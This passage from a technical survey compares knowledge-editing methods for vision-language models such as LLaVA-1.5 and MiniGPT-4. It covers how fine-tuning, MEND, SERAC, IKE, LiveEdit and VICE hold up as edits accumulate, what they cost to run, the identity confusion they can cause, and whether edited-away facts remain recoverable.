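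Song and colleagues also tested the editor without the gate after 1,000 edits. Image generality rose from 84.53 to 89.02 percent, while image locality fell from 88.39 to 25.97 percent. The gate therefore lowered generality by about 4 points and raised locality by about 62, a far better trade-off than GRACE's radius gives on OKEDIT.

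## Which editors keep working as edits accumulate?

In tests on LLaVA-1.5 with up to 1,000 edits, VICE and LiveEdit keep working best. VICE scores almost the same after 1,000 VLKEB edits as after one, while LiveEdit loses about 4 points on reliability and 11 on each form of generality. Fine-tuning gradually loses earlier edits. MEND can stop working within a few dozen edits. SERAC keeps every edit but applies the wrong one more and more often.

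### How each editor fails

Fine-tuning trains only on the latest edit, so nothing in its loss protects the earlier ones. Suppose each edit is a single training step on one matrix, with input vector $u_t$, output gradient $\delta_t$ and step size $\alpha$. If $W_1$ is the matrix just after the first edit and $W_T$ the matrix after $T$ edits, the output for the first edit's input is

$$W_T\,u_1 = W_1\,u_1 - \alpha\sum_{t=2}^{T}\delta_t\,(u_t^{\top}u_1)$$

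Each later edit shifts the output for the first edited input in proportion to the dot product of the two input vectors. If a later edit changes the answer for a photograph of another city to "Tulsa", and that photograph's input vector resembles the one for Wichita Falls, the answer for Wichita Falls also moves towards "Tulsa".

MEND's later updates also interfere with earlier ones. In addition, its editing network was trained to reshape gradients computed at the original weights, but every edit after the first uses gradients computed at weights that have already changed. A bad update can damage the model and make the next gradient even less like those in training. These errors compound quickly. If each update were twice as large as the one before, the twentieth would be more than 500,000 times as large as the first.

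In SERAC, old entries never change, but each new entry is another candidate for a false match. Suppose each stored edit had the same small chance $q$ of matching an unrelated query, independently of the others. With $n$ edits, the chance of at least one false match would be

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

For $q = 0.001$, this is 0.1 percent with one edit, 9.5 percent with 100 and 63 percent with 1,000. Real matches aren't independent, because a query that resembles one stored question often resembles many. Still, a threshold that works for one edit may be too loose for 1,000. Queries within an edit's scope also get harder to match correctly, since the right edit must score higher than all the others.

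### VLKEB's sequential test

Huang and colleagues left every edit in place and tested earlier edits after up to 100 later ones. With fine-tuning, reliability and both forms of generality fell as later edits accumulated. Tuning the vision side kept answers to text questions stable, but tuning the language model did not. After more than ten later edits, portability was below the unedited models' average of 36.80 percent.

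With MEND, the models' scores for possible next tokens became invalid ("NaN", or "not a number") after 50 edits on BLIP-2, about 14 on MiniGPT-4 and about 20 on LLaVA-1.5. Huang and colleagues attribute this failure to the changing weights. So MEND's excellent image locality after a single edit is a poor reason to choose it for a model that needs regular corrections.

SERAC kept its reliability and image generality but lost text generality, because it often retrieved the wrong edit for reworded questions.

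#### What the missing IKE results mean

Huang and colleagues left out IKE and Knowledge Editor because both need the edit supplied with every query. In *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration*, Pan, Fan and colleagues (2024) also exclude IKE from sequential tests, calling its setup there "meaningless", but they do test Knowledge Editor.

In single editing, the evaluator gives IKE the right edit. A deployed system with 1,000 edits would have to put them all in the prompt or choose one for each query. At 20 tokens per edit, the full list would take 20,000 tokens. On VLKEB, it would also contain many near-identical questions about "the picture" with different answers, and nothing to link each answer to its photograph.

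Choosing one edit requires a retriever. Let $r$ be the probability that the retriever supplies the right edit for a query within scope, and $a$ the probability that the model then answers correctly. If the model almost never gives the new answer without the right edit, generality is about $ra$. IKE's single-edit scores measure $a$ with $r$ fixed at 1, so they are upper estimates of its generality in practice.

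The reported scores for in-context editing may not be greatly inflated. VICE, which adds a learned retriever to in-context editing, ranked the right edit first for 98.5 percent of reworded questions and 97.3 percent of new pictures on MMEdit's visual questions. A retriever could also improve IKE's poor locality, because it can leave the edit out of unrelated prompts.

IKE's portability, its clearest advantage on VLKEB, is more doubtful when the system has to find the edit itself. A retriever trained on rewordings might miss the question "In which state is the location in the image situated?" because it resembles the Fort Smith edit less than a rewording does. Wang, Wu and colleagues don't report portability for VICE, so their results don't show whether IKE would keep this advantage.

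### From one edit to 1,000

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced LiveEdit and tested it on sequences of up to 1,000 edits. Wang, Wu and colleagues later copied the scores for MEND, SERAC and LiveEdit from that paper and ran fine-tuning and VICE themselves. The copied scores for one and 1,000 edits match the original table. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 on VLKEB, in percent:

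| Editor | Edits | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 1 | 100.00 | 98.74 | 99.92 | 76.13 | 84.15 |
| | 100 | 75.91 | 72.95 | 74.89 | 56.36 | 70.29 |
| | 1,000 | 65.30 | 62.67 | 63.87 | 33.89 | 37.32 |
| MEND | 1 | 92.13 | 91.28 | 90.22 | 89.19 | 90.13 |
| | 100 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
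| | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| SERAC | 1 | 89.77 | 89.11 | 87.92 | 66.68 | 14.20 |
| | 100 | 72.25 | 62.43 | 70.68 | 53.73 | 13.69 |
| | 1,000 | 60.93 | 56.49 | 60.06 | 52.94 | 15.04 |
| LiveEdit | 1 | 96.43 | 95.22 | 93.72 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| | 100 | 94.56 | 90.65 | 89.56 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| | 1,000 | 92.22 | 83.97 | 82.75 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| VICE | 1 | 99.98 | 98.27 | 96.72 | 100.00 | 99.98 |
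| | 100 | 99.98 | 98.27 | 97.14 | 100.00 | 99.85 |
| | 1,000 | 99.98 | 98.26 | 96.75 | 100.00 | 98.32 |

The trend for each editor is more trustworthy than the gaps between VICE and the copied rows, because the two papers used different setups. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the last layer, but got 94.29 percent reliability after one edit instead of 100, and 75.35 percent image locality after 1,000 edits instead of 37.32. VICE's 3.6-point lead in reliability over LiveEdit after one edit could therefore come from the setup. Differences in setup less easily explain why LiveEdit lost 11 points of image generality over the sequence while VICE lost none.

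VICE does less well on MMEdit's captions. As the number of edits rose from one to 1,000, its image generality on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 79.61 to 60.91 percent, although its reliability stayed at 98.91 percent. LiveEdit's image generality fell from 78.27 to 57.05 percent. Caption requests are probably worded much alike, so VICE has to find the right edit almost entirely from the new picture. On MMEdit's visual questions, LiveEdit has slightly better text generality than VICE after 1,000 edits, 90.16 percent against 87.03.

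#### Why SERAC's reliability falls here

SERAC's reliability drops by 29 points in this table, whereas Huang and colleagues found it steady. One difference is that Chen and colleagues used a counterfactual model with 125 million parameters for LLaVA-1.5, while the VLKEB experiments used a copy of LLaVA-1.5's 7-billion-parameter language model. The smaller model may explain the lower starting score, but it can't explain the decline because it doesn't change as the cache grows.

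False retrieval is the more likely cause. Over 1,000 edits, the same version of SERAC lost 35 points of reliability on MMEdit's captions, where the requests probably differ little in wording, but less than 4 points on MMEdit's visual questions, which are more varied. RECIPE, another editor that retrieves edits by their text, similarly fell from 92.67 to 62.00 percent on VLKEB but only from 91.37 to 87.00 percent on MMEdit's visual questions. When many edits ask nearly the same question about different photographs, a text-only retriever can fail even on the original wording.

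#### How soon does MEND collapse?

Studies disagree about how quickly reliability falls as edits accumulate. On LLaVA-1.5, Chen and colleagues report that MEND's reliability on VLKEB had fallen to 0.18 percent after ten edits. On MiniGPT-4, Pan and colleagues measured 85.1 percent on MMEdit's visual questions after 20 edits, past the point where Huang and colleagues saw invalid outputs on VLKEB. Wang, Wu and colleagues report a reproduced result of 37.34 percent for the same model and task after only ten edits. Differences in training or step size could greatly affect these results, so the figures of 14, 20 and 50 edits are not fixed limits for these models.

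Collapse can also take a milder form, in which the model still works but doesn't retain the edits. After 1,000 edits to BLIP-2 on MMEdit's visual questions, MEND left 91.74 percent of text-only answers unchanged, but its reliability was 15.84 percent, lower than the 20.57 percent Chen and colleagues report with no editor.

### Editors designed for many edits

#### LiveEdit: one small module per edit

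LiveEdit freezes the base model and gives each edit its own expert, a pair of small matrices $U_i$ and $V_i$ that adjust the hidden state at layer 21. A separately trained generator produces the expert from the hidden states for the edit's picture, question and answer. Adding a new expert doesn't change the earlier ones.

For each query, LiveEdit chooses experts in two steps. It first extracts the visual features relevant to the question and keeps only the experts whose edit picture is similar enough. The cutoff comes from comparing the query with a learned reference vector, so nobody has to set a threshold by hand. It then scores each remaining expert by how well its edit question matches the query. If those text scores are $s_i$, the new hidden state is

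$$h' = h + \sum_i w_i\,\rho(hU_i^{\top})V_i, \qquad w_i = \sigma(s_i)\,\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $\rho$ sets negative numbers to zero, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. The fraction divides influence among the remaining experts, and the sigmoid can reduce the influence of all of them. If only one expert remains and its text score is $-4$, the fraction is 1, but the sigmoid lowers the expert's weight to 0.018, so the query goes through almost unchanged.

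An experiment with 1,000 edits to BLIP-2 supports this design. When Chen and colleagues removed the part of the training loss that teaches the sigmoid which questions match, image locality on visual questions fell from 97.38 to 76.93 percent.

The formula may also explain why LiveEdit generalizes less well on VLKEB as edits accumulate. If three experts pass the picture check and all have a text score of 4, each gets a weight of about 0.33, so the right expert has only a third of its usual effect. Such ties become more likely as more edits are stored, and VLKEB's questions are too similar for the text scores to separate the experts.

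#### UniKE: new neurons and retrieved hidden states

Pan and colleagues developed UniKE to combine weight editing with in-context editing. Both parts work with keys and values inside the last four layers of the language model. UniKE keeps the original weights and adds ten key-value pairs to the MLP in each of those layers:

$$\text{MLP}'(q) = \text{MLP}(q) + \text{act}(qK' + b')\,V'$$

The new keys $K'$ and bias $b'$ determine which inputs $q$ activate the addition, and the new values $V'$ determine its effect. The addition has no separate gate to switch it off, so it behaves much like a weight edit even though the old weights stay the same.

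The in-context part relies on a property of attention. When a prompt contains extra examples, the attention output for a token in the user's question is a weighted average:

$$h = (1-w)\,h_{\text{input}} + w\,h_{\text{examples}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of attention that goes to the examples. UniKE can therefore leave the examples out of the prompt and mix in stored hidden states instead. It retrieves the 40 closest states from a memory of more than 15,000 examples and gives them more weight when they are relevant to the input. (The printed formula has the weights the wrong way round, but the explanation makes the intention clear.)

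After one edit to MiniGPT-4 on visual questions, the new MLP pairs alone scored 67.4 percent on image generality and 83.1 percent on image locality. Retrieved states alone scored 93.3 and 30.5 percent. The full editor, which combines the two, scored 92.8 and 88.8 percent, nearly matching the better generality score and exceeding both locality scores.

After 20 edits, UniKE's reliability had fallen from 98.0 to 88.9 percent and its image generality from 92.8 to 81.2 percent. SERAC nearly matched it on image generality, at 81.0 percent, but scored only 10.7 percent on image locality, compared with UniKE's 79.6 percent. Pan and colleagues stopped at 20 edits, when UniKE was still losing accuracy, so their results are weak evidence for using it with hundreds of edits.

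#### ROSE and ScopeEdit

ROSE, the gated side-memory editor from Song and colleagues, leaves the base weights alone and uses orthogonal subspaces to limit interference between edits. If the inputs to two edits were exactly orthogonal, their dot product would be zero, so the corresponding term in the fine-tuning sum would vanish and the later edit would leave the earlier one intact. But a layer with 4,096 inputs allows at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, and the inputs for edits about similar pictures start out close together.

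After 1,000 VLKEB edits to LLaVA-1.5, ROSE's image generality is close to LiveEdit's, but its image locality is about 12 points lower.

Li, Zhang and colleagues designed ScopeEdit, a recursive editor that changes the base weights, for a continuous stream of edits. An editor can be highly reliable over such a stream and still miss related questions or damage unrelated answers, as M-ORE's failures and LoRA's results on M3Bench showed.

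### What the editors cost to run

Fine-tuning and MEND add nothing to the model's size or to the work for each query, because the edits replace existing weights. WISE's overhead is small and doesn't grow with the number of edits. The other editors need more storage with every edit:

| Editor | Added for each edit | Extra work for each query |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | About 3 kilobytes in the original text-only experiments | Compare the query with the cache, and run the counterfactual model on a match |
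| LiveEdit | 160 kilobytes | Compare the query with stored features and apply any matching experts |
| UniKE | Ten key-value pairs in each of four layers | Run the larger MLPs and retrieve 40 hidden states |
| VICE | A picture, its summary, the new fact and demonstrations | Run CLIP and, on a match, process a much longer prompt |

Chen and colleagues report that an edit to LLaVA-1.5 with LiveEdit takes about 0.32 seconds on an A800 GPU. Training LiveEdit's generator and routing beforehand takes about two days on the same kind of GPU. Each edit takes up 160 kilobytes, which is 40,960 numbers at four bytes each, with 32,768 for the expert and 8,192 for the features used in routing. A thousand edits take up about 160 megabytes, which is small next to a model with 7 billion parameters.

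Pan and colleagues say only that a UniKE edit takes "a matter of seconds". If each edit adds its own key-value pairs, UniKE stores 327,680 numbers per edit in a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, eight times as many as LiveEdit.

Searching VICE's memory should take little compute, even with many edits. Comparing a query with 1,000 stored vectors of 256 numbers takes 256,000 multiplications, far fewer than a 7-billion-parameter model needs for a single token. Most of the extra computation comes from the longer prompt. Each image summary can have up to 128 tokens, so ten demonstrations could add more than 1,000 tokens for the summaries alone, compared with the 576 vectors that LLaVA uses for the picture itself.

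VICE retrieves only one edit at a time, so the prompt doesn't grow with the number of stored edits. It adds text only to queries that match an edit. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge the longer prompts as a drawback and suggest more compact prompts and compressed memory as improvements.

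## What do the external editors leave unchanged inside the model?

External editors leave the old knowledge in place. After the Fort Smith edit, the base model still recognizes Wichita Falls and places it in Texas. With IKE and SERAC, the old answer returns as soon as someone removes the new fact from the prompt or cache. With GRACE and WISE, the model still uses its original weights for every query that doesn't trigger an edit.

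"The model is unchanged" can mean that the weights stay the same, that the hidden states on an edited query stay the same, or that someone can still get the old fact out of the model.

### Weights, hidden states and recoverable facts

External editors leave the model's weights unchanged by design. The claim that they also leave its hidden states unchanged is false whenever the base model itself gives the new answer. The model turns its last hidden state into a word by a fixed calculation, so if the answer changes and the weights don't, at least one hidden state must have changed.

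| Editor | Base model's hidden states when the edit applies | What brings the old answer back |
|---|---|---|
| IKE | Different at every position after the new fact, from the first attention layer onwards | Removing the new fact from the prompt |
| SERAC | None, because the counterfactual model answers instead | Emptying the cache, or a query that the classifier rejects |
| GRACE | The same up to the chosen layer, different after it | Deleting the entry, or a query outside its radius |
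| WISE | The same up to the edited layer, different after it | Sending the query to the original matrix |

In LLaVA's language model, each position attends only to earlier ones. If the photograph comes before the new fact in IKE's prompt, the model processes the photograph as it did before the edit, and only the later text positions can use "Fort Smith". GRACE replaces only the last token's hidden state, so the image positions still contain whatever the model computed about Wichita Falls. Later layers can still attend to those positions, which could lead the model back to "Texas" on a follow-up question.

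The system's operator can always recover the old fact by switching the editor off. Anyone with a copy of the base weights has the unedited model. A user who can only send queries gets the old answer whenever the editor fails to recognize a query as in scope.

Leaving the weights unchanged is mostly an advantage for correcting mistakes, because the operator can undo a bad edit exactly. But some people also propose editing as a way to remove private information from a model. An external editor can only stop the system from revealing that information in response to queries the editor catches.

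### Two stored edits don't make a chain

If the old knowledge stays in the model, an edit has to override it on every question that depends on the edited fact. SERAC's edits can fail to do this on VLKEB even when the score improves. When Huang and colleagues added a second edit that contained the answer, SERAC's portability rose on all five models, with gains ranging from 3.6 points on MiniGPT-4 to 27.7 points on LLaVA-1.5.

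Huang and colleagues looked at what SERAC had retrieved and found that some questions resembled the second fact more than the first edit. In those cases, SERAC supplied only the second fact. They compare this to a "cheat sheet" and conclude that SERAC did not apply the first edit at all.

The design makes this almost inevitable. SERAC passes only the best-matching edit to the counterfactual model. Suppose the cache holds these two entries:

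- "Can you identify the location shown in the picture? Fort Smith"
- "In which state is Fort Smith situated? Arkansas"

The question "In which state is the location in the image situated?" shares most of its words with the entry about the state, so the classifier retrieves that entry and the counterfactual model uses it to answer "Arkansas". Because the classifier compares only text, it would retrieve the same entry for a photograph of Paris, and the answer would probably be "Arkansas" again. The correct answer for the photograph of Wichita Falls therefore doesn't show that the system has connected the photograph with Fort Smith.

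If SERAC retrieved the entry about the photograph instead, the counterfactual model would need to have Fort Smith's state stored in its weights already, and the second edit would make no difference. A system could in principle chain the edits by retrieving twice, first to name the place in the picture and then to look up facts about that name.

### Does one edit carry over to the facts that follow from it?

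MC-MKE's consistency metric tests this for a single edit. In the Messi example from Zhang and colleagues, correcting the name should also change the model's answer about which club the man in the photograph plays for.

This is a cleaner test than VLKEB's portability for two reasons. Each replacement entity had to have a fact that the three original test models had already learned, so those models had the textual knowledge they needed even when they failed. Zhang and colleagues also counted only questions whose correct answer changes with the edit, so an unedited model should score close to zero, unlike on VLKEB.

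The table shows consistency, scored by exact match, after edits to the link between picture and entity, with reliability in brackets. Zhang and colleagues later added LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model, but didn't report MEND results for it.

| Editor | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-v2 | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language layer | 9.09 (98.48) | 8.71 (95.76) | 10.61 (100.00) |
| Fine-tuning, connector | 38.07 (89.57) | 16.67 (98.04) | 43.56 (99.67) |
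| MEND, language model | 9.46 (88.58) | 4.54 (26.52) | – |
| MEND, vision side | 18.37 (32.39) | 11.36 (7.57) | – |
| IKE | 49.05 (68.26) | 60.60 (47.61) | 40.53 (21.41) |
| SERAC | 9.09 (98.48) | 8.71 (95.76) | 10.61 (100.00) |

After its language layer was fine-tuned, InstructBLIP gave the new name for 98 percent of the photographs but the matching follow-up answer for only 9 percent. SERAC's scores are the same because its counterfactual model on this benchmark is a fine-tuned copy of the language model. Zhang and colleagues point out that a classifier can send the question to the right model, but that model still has to work out the answer.

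IKE has the highest consistency on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and comes within about three points of connector tuning on LLaVA-OneVision. On MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-OneVision, models using IKE answer the follow-up question correctly more often than they name the new entity correctly, so they can't always be identifying the entity and then recalling a fact about it. The follow-up answers are often languages, countries or continents that many entities share, so some of IKE's consistency may come from models dropping the old answer and giving the right one by chance.

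Zhang and colleagues also tested edits in the other direction, changing a textual fact and then asking about it with a photograph. For example, they edited the model to answer that the novel *Invisible Man* was written in Sanskrit, then showed it a picture of the book and asked for its language. Fine-tuning the language layer scored 90.43, 91.24 and 98.78 percent on the three models. But this test counts the edited answer as correct, so a model that answers "Sanskrit" to every question would pass. The fine-tuned models kept at most 4 percent of their answers to unrelated questions, so they were probably close to repeating the edited answer regardless of the question.

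SERAC got the same consistency scores on these textual edits but kept about 90 percent of unrelated answers unchanged. Its classifier could evidently tell related questions from unrelated ones, at least when the unrelated ones were chosen at random. SERAC therefore repeats an edited answer reliably in a new setting, but does badly when the model has to use the edit to work out a different answer. IKE's scores varied more across models, from 73.73 percent on InstructBLIP to 28.00 on LLaVA-OneVision and 21.18 on MiniGPT-v2.

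### When the old entity takes the new name

The low consistency scores raise the question of what an edited model recognises in an image. Wu and colleagues investigated this with EC-Bench, a set of 1,545 edits from VLKEB with new test questions. One edit is meant to make the model identify a photograph of the actor Jack Webb as Joseph Cotten. When they are then asked "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" without any picture, many edited models answer "Joseph Cotten". Wu and colleagues call this Entity Identity Confusion.

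| Editor | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.1 | 31.8 | 24.7 |
| Fine-tuning, language layer | 99.1 | 69.7 | 88.2 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 26.1 | 31.8 | 24.7 |
| Knowledge Editor | 96.1 | 89.9 | 92.3 |
| MEND | 97.2 | 94.2 | 68.8 |
| SERAC | 75.4 | 80.2 | 53.6 |
| IKE | 66.9 | 67.5 | 57.5 |

These rates are token accuracies, so even unedited models appear to make the mistake a quarter of the time. The increase over the unedited model is more informative, at 33 to 41 points for IKE, 29 to 49 for SERAC and 44 to 71 for MEND. The study tested only two external editors, IKE and SERAC, so it has no rates for GRACE or WISE.

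#### The proposed cause

Wu and colleagues argue that the edited model has taken the renaming shortcut. It still represents the man in the photograph as Jack Webb and has only learned to output the name Joseph Cotten for him. The last few layers run after the model has identified the man and recalled facts about him, so the easiest way for an edit there to produce the new name is to attach it to the representation of Jack Webb. A written question about Webb leads to a similar representation, so the model also answers it with Cotten's name.

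To test whether the model still recognizes the old entity, they showed it the photograph and asked it to choose between two answers. For Jack Webb, the question was whether the man is best known for playing Joe Friday (Webb's role) or Holly Martins (Cotten's). They also used VLKEB's portability questions to ask about facts that hold for the new entity.

The next table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5. It includes versions of fine-tuning and MEND that edit earlier layers of the language model, the remedy Wu and colleagues propose.

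| Editor | Reliability | Identity confusion | Chooses the old entity's option | Facts about the new entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning, late layer | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuning, early layer | 99.5 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| MEND, late layers | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 |
| MEND, early layers | 98.6 | 59.7 | 92.6 | 43.9 |
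| MEND, vision side | 70.7 | 26.1 | 87.6 | 54.3 |
| SERAC | 99.6 | 75.4 | 92.2 | 48.1 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 66.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |

MEND's results fit the explanation best. After an edit to the late layers, the model almost always gives the new name for the man in the photograph. But it chooses the old entity's role as often as the unedited model does, so the edit has changed the name without changing which person the model recognizes.

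SERAC scores exactly the same as the unedited model on the two-option questions. Its classifier probably sent most of these questions to the base model, because their format doesn't resemble anything in the cache.

IKE's score of 45.4 percent is harder to interpret. The old entity's option is always A, so the score could reflect either recognition or a habit of choosing A, and guessing would score about 50 percent. IKE's prompt may have disrupted the model's answers instead of making it identify the man as Cotten. Still, the model did much better on facts about the new entity, which suggests that it used the new name at least some of the time. On MiniGPT-4, IKE barely reduced how often the model chose the old option (from 73.0 to 70.6 percent), although the score on facts about the new entity rose by 12 points.

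#### Does the explanation fit external editors?

Wu and colleagues describe the confusion as contamination of the model's textual knowledge. For IKE and SERAC, this can't be literally true, because neither method changes the base weights. If someone removes the edit, the model can again correctly answer who Jack Webb is.

A simpler explanation is that the model copies the edited answer. EC-Bench makes each test question by replacing the reference to the image with the entity's name, so "Who is the actor featured in this image?" becomes "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" IKE's prompt contains the original question with the answer "Joseph Cotten", followed by the reworded question. A model that copies too readily will answer "Joseph Cotten" without linking the two actors. SERAC's text classifier would also rate the questions as similar and pass the edit to a counterfactual model trained to follow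 edits.

The text-locality scores support this. SERAC left only 43.5 percent of LLaVA-1.5's answers to unrelated text questions unchanged in these experiments, and IKE left 53.0 percent. SERAC scored 99.98 percent in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and Wu and colleagues say they kept the same settings, so the classifier may have been unusually permissive here. Asking "Who is the actor Cary Grant?" after the same edit could help separate copying from a false link between two people. If the model answered "Joseph Cotten" again, the problem would be that the edit applies too widely, not that the model has confused Webb with Cotten.

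The same objection partly applies to weight edits, since late-layer fine-tuning also left only 59.3 percent of text answers unchanged. It applies less to MEND, which left 81.4 percent of those answers unchanged but scored 97.2 percent on identity confusion.

#### Editing earlier in the model

When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of LLaVA-1.5 at a time, identity confusion rose with the depth of the layer, slowly over the first few layers, faster in the middle and very steeply near the end. The sharp rise begins roughly where earlier research found that LLaVA forms its representation of an entity, which is good evidence for Wu and colleagues' explanation.

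Fine-tuning the vision side avoids the confusion completely, but only because it can't affect questions without a picture. To show that such an edit creates a proper new link, the model has to do better on the other two tests, and it does so on LLaVA-1.5. On the other models, the gain in facts about the new entity is tiny, from 38.1 to 39.5 percent on MiniGPT-4 and from 31.7 to 32.1 on Qwen-VL. (The MiniGPT-4 results for MEND on the vision side are identical to those for fine-tuning on all eight metrics, which is probably a copying error.)

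Wu and colleagues tried the remedy only with fine-tuning and MEND, because IKE and SERAC don't edit a layer. The natural remedy for external editors is a better scope check. For example, VICE uses the picture in its check, so it might not apply an image edit to a written question about Jack Webb, which has no picture.

### Do weight edits remove the old fact?

External editors leave the old fact in the model by design. MEND's results on the two-option questions give some reason to doubt that weight edits replace it. Three studies of text-only models add to that doubt, though they are only indirect evidence about vision-language models.

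#### The old answer can return in a different context

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies "superficial editing", in which an edited model passes the usual tests but fails when other text comes before the question. In the paper's example, the model correctly names the new US president, but goes back to Joe Biden if the prompt first asks whether Biden is the president.

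Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of added text, all of which mention the old answer. On Llama 3 8B, the old answer returned in 38 to 62 percent of cases after ROME edits, depending on the kind of text. It returned in 29 to 49 percent after fine-tuning and 34 to 35 percent after MEND. The researchers built the test set from cases that showed the problem, so these figures don't estimate how often edits fail in general.

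The result also doesn't prove that the old fact is still in the weights. If the prompt mentions Biden, the model may simply copy the name, much as it copies "Fort Smith" from an IKE prompt. Xie and colleagues trace the reversal mainly to attention in later layers and argue that certain attention heads there encode the original knowledge. But copying from the prompt would also depend on attention, so the location alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The study does show that an edit can look perfect on the standard metrics and still be easy to override.

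#### One mask reverses many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, avoided this difficulty by leaving the prompt unchanged. They trained a mask that sets a small share of the weights in an edited matrix to zero. They used the same mask for thousands of different edits, then tested it on 1,700 facts not used in its training.

| Model | Weights set to zero | ROME edits: old answer beats new one | ROME edits: same top answer as before editing |
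|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |

Without the mask, the old answer beat the new one in less than 2 percent of cases. The mask removes a weight's original value along with the change, so it doesn't restore the original matrix. Most of what the model needs to recall the old fact must therefore have survived, either in the rest of that matrix or in other layers.

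Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME suppresses a fact instead of overwriting it. In their account, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, later attention layers give it too much weight, and the old fact no longer reaches the output. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 35 times as much to the new answer as it usually does to a true one. Edited answers had an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answers before editing. When they kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent, so the masked weights seem to matter for making an edit as well as for keeping it.

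A mask over a large matrix has millions of entries, and the training facts covered only ten relations and 236 different original answers, so some of the recovery could come from the mask learning to favour common answers. That seems unlikely to explain most of the recovery, but a test on new relations would be more convincing. MEMIT, a relative of ROME that edits several layers, gave similar results, with 70 to 78 percent of unseen edits reversed. Holmov and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or MEND.

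#### Recovery without changing the weights

In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked whether changing only the input can bring back old facts. They trained a short signal to put before the question and left the edited weights unchanged. They used the same signal for many facts, so it can't contain the answer to each one.

Across three text models and five weight editors, the edited model's top answer matched the original model's for 80.07 percent of facts not used in training. A version made of ordinary text tokens recovered 49.0 percent. The five editors were MEMIT and four newer methods, and did not include ROME, MEND or fine-tuning.

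The 80 percent figure is slightly inflated for two reasons. The edits failed for 3 to 15 percent of the test facts, and some of those may count as recovered although the model never lost them. A signal of this kind also improved factual recall in unedited models by a relative 53.9 percent, so part of its effect may be a general improvement in recall. But a general improvement could bring back the old answer only if the edited model still had some way to produce it.

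Together with the mask results, this is good evidence that common weight editors leave much of the old knowledge in text models. In practice, that knowledge is harder to recover than after an external edit. Anyone who can remove an IKE or SERAC edit is certain to get the old answer back. Recovering it after a weight edit requires finding a way around the change, which doesn't work for every fact.

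There could be more than one way to recover old information from an edited vision-language model. After the Fort Smith edit, the model might still link the photograph to Wichita Falls, and it almost certainly still stores which state Wichita Falls is in. An editor could weaken one of these associations and leave the other intact, so a test that uses only text, or only the edited photograph, could miss what remains.

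### What a successful edit shows about where a fact is stored

A successful external edit shows nothing about where the model stored the old fact. Neither IKE nor GRACE has to locate the fact to override it, since IKE works through the prompt and GRACE needs only a layer whose output can change the answer.

A successful weight edit doesn't show where the model stores a fact, even though it changes particular weights. On LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuning reached 99.5 percent reliability in an early layer of the language model, 99.4 percent in a late layer and 99.9 percent in the connector. The link between a photograph and a name can't be stored entirely in each of these places, so the scores show only that training any of them can change the model's answer.

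MC-MKE provides an even clearer case, in which Zhang and colleagues paired each written question in the textual edits with a black picture to keep the usual input format. Fine-tuning only the connector then produced the new answer for 91.75 percent of these edits on InstructBLIP, 98.78 percent on MiniGPT-v2 and 99.69 percent on LLaVA-OneVision. The connector translates pictures for the language model, so it is unlikely to store facts such as the language in which a novel was written. Training probably changed the vectors for the black picture until they pushed the language model towards the new answer. When the test used a photograph of the book instead, the new answer appeared only 31.67 percent of the time on MiniGPT-v2 and 12.02 percent on LLaVA-OneVision.

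How an edit spreads is better evidence than whether it succeeds. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, consistency was higher for edits to what a picture shows when fine-tuning or MEND changed the vision side, and for edits to textual facts when they changed the language model. This fits the idea that the vision side handles what a picture shows and the language model handles textual facts, although some of the gaps are small and the textual edits did a lot of damage elsewhere. The rise in identity confusion with depth similarly suggests that LLaVA has already recognized the entity by its later layers.

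For text models, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* had already reported that the layers where editing works can differ from those identified by causal tracing. Holmov and colleagues' results offer one possible reason. If ROME works by overpowering the old fact with a stronger signal, the best layer to edit is one from which a strong signal reaches the output, and the model may store the fact itself elsewhere.
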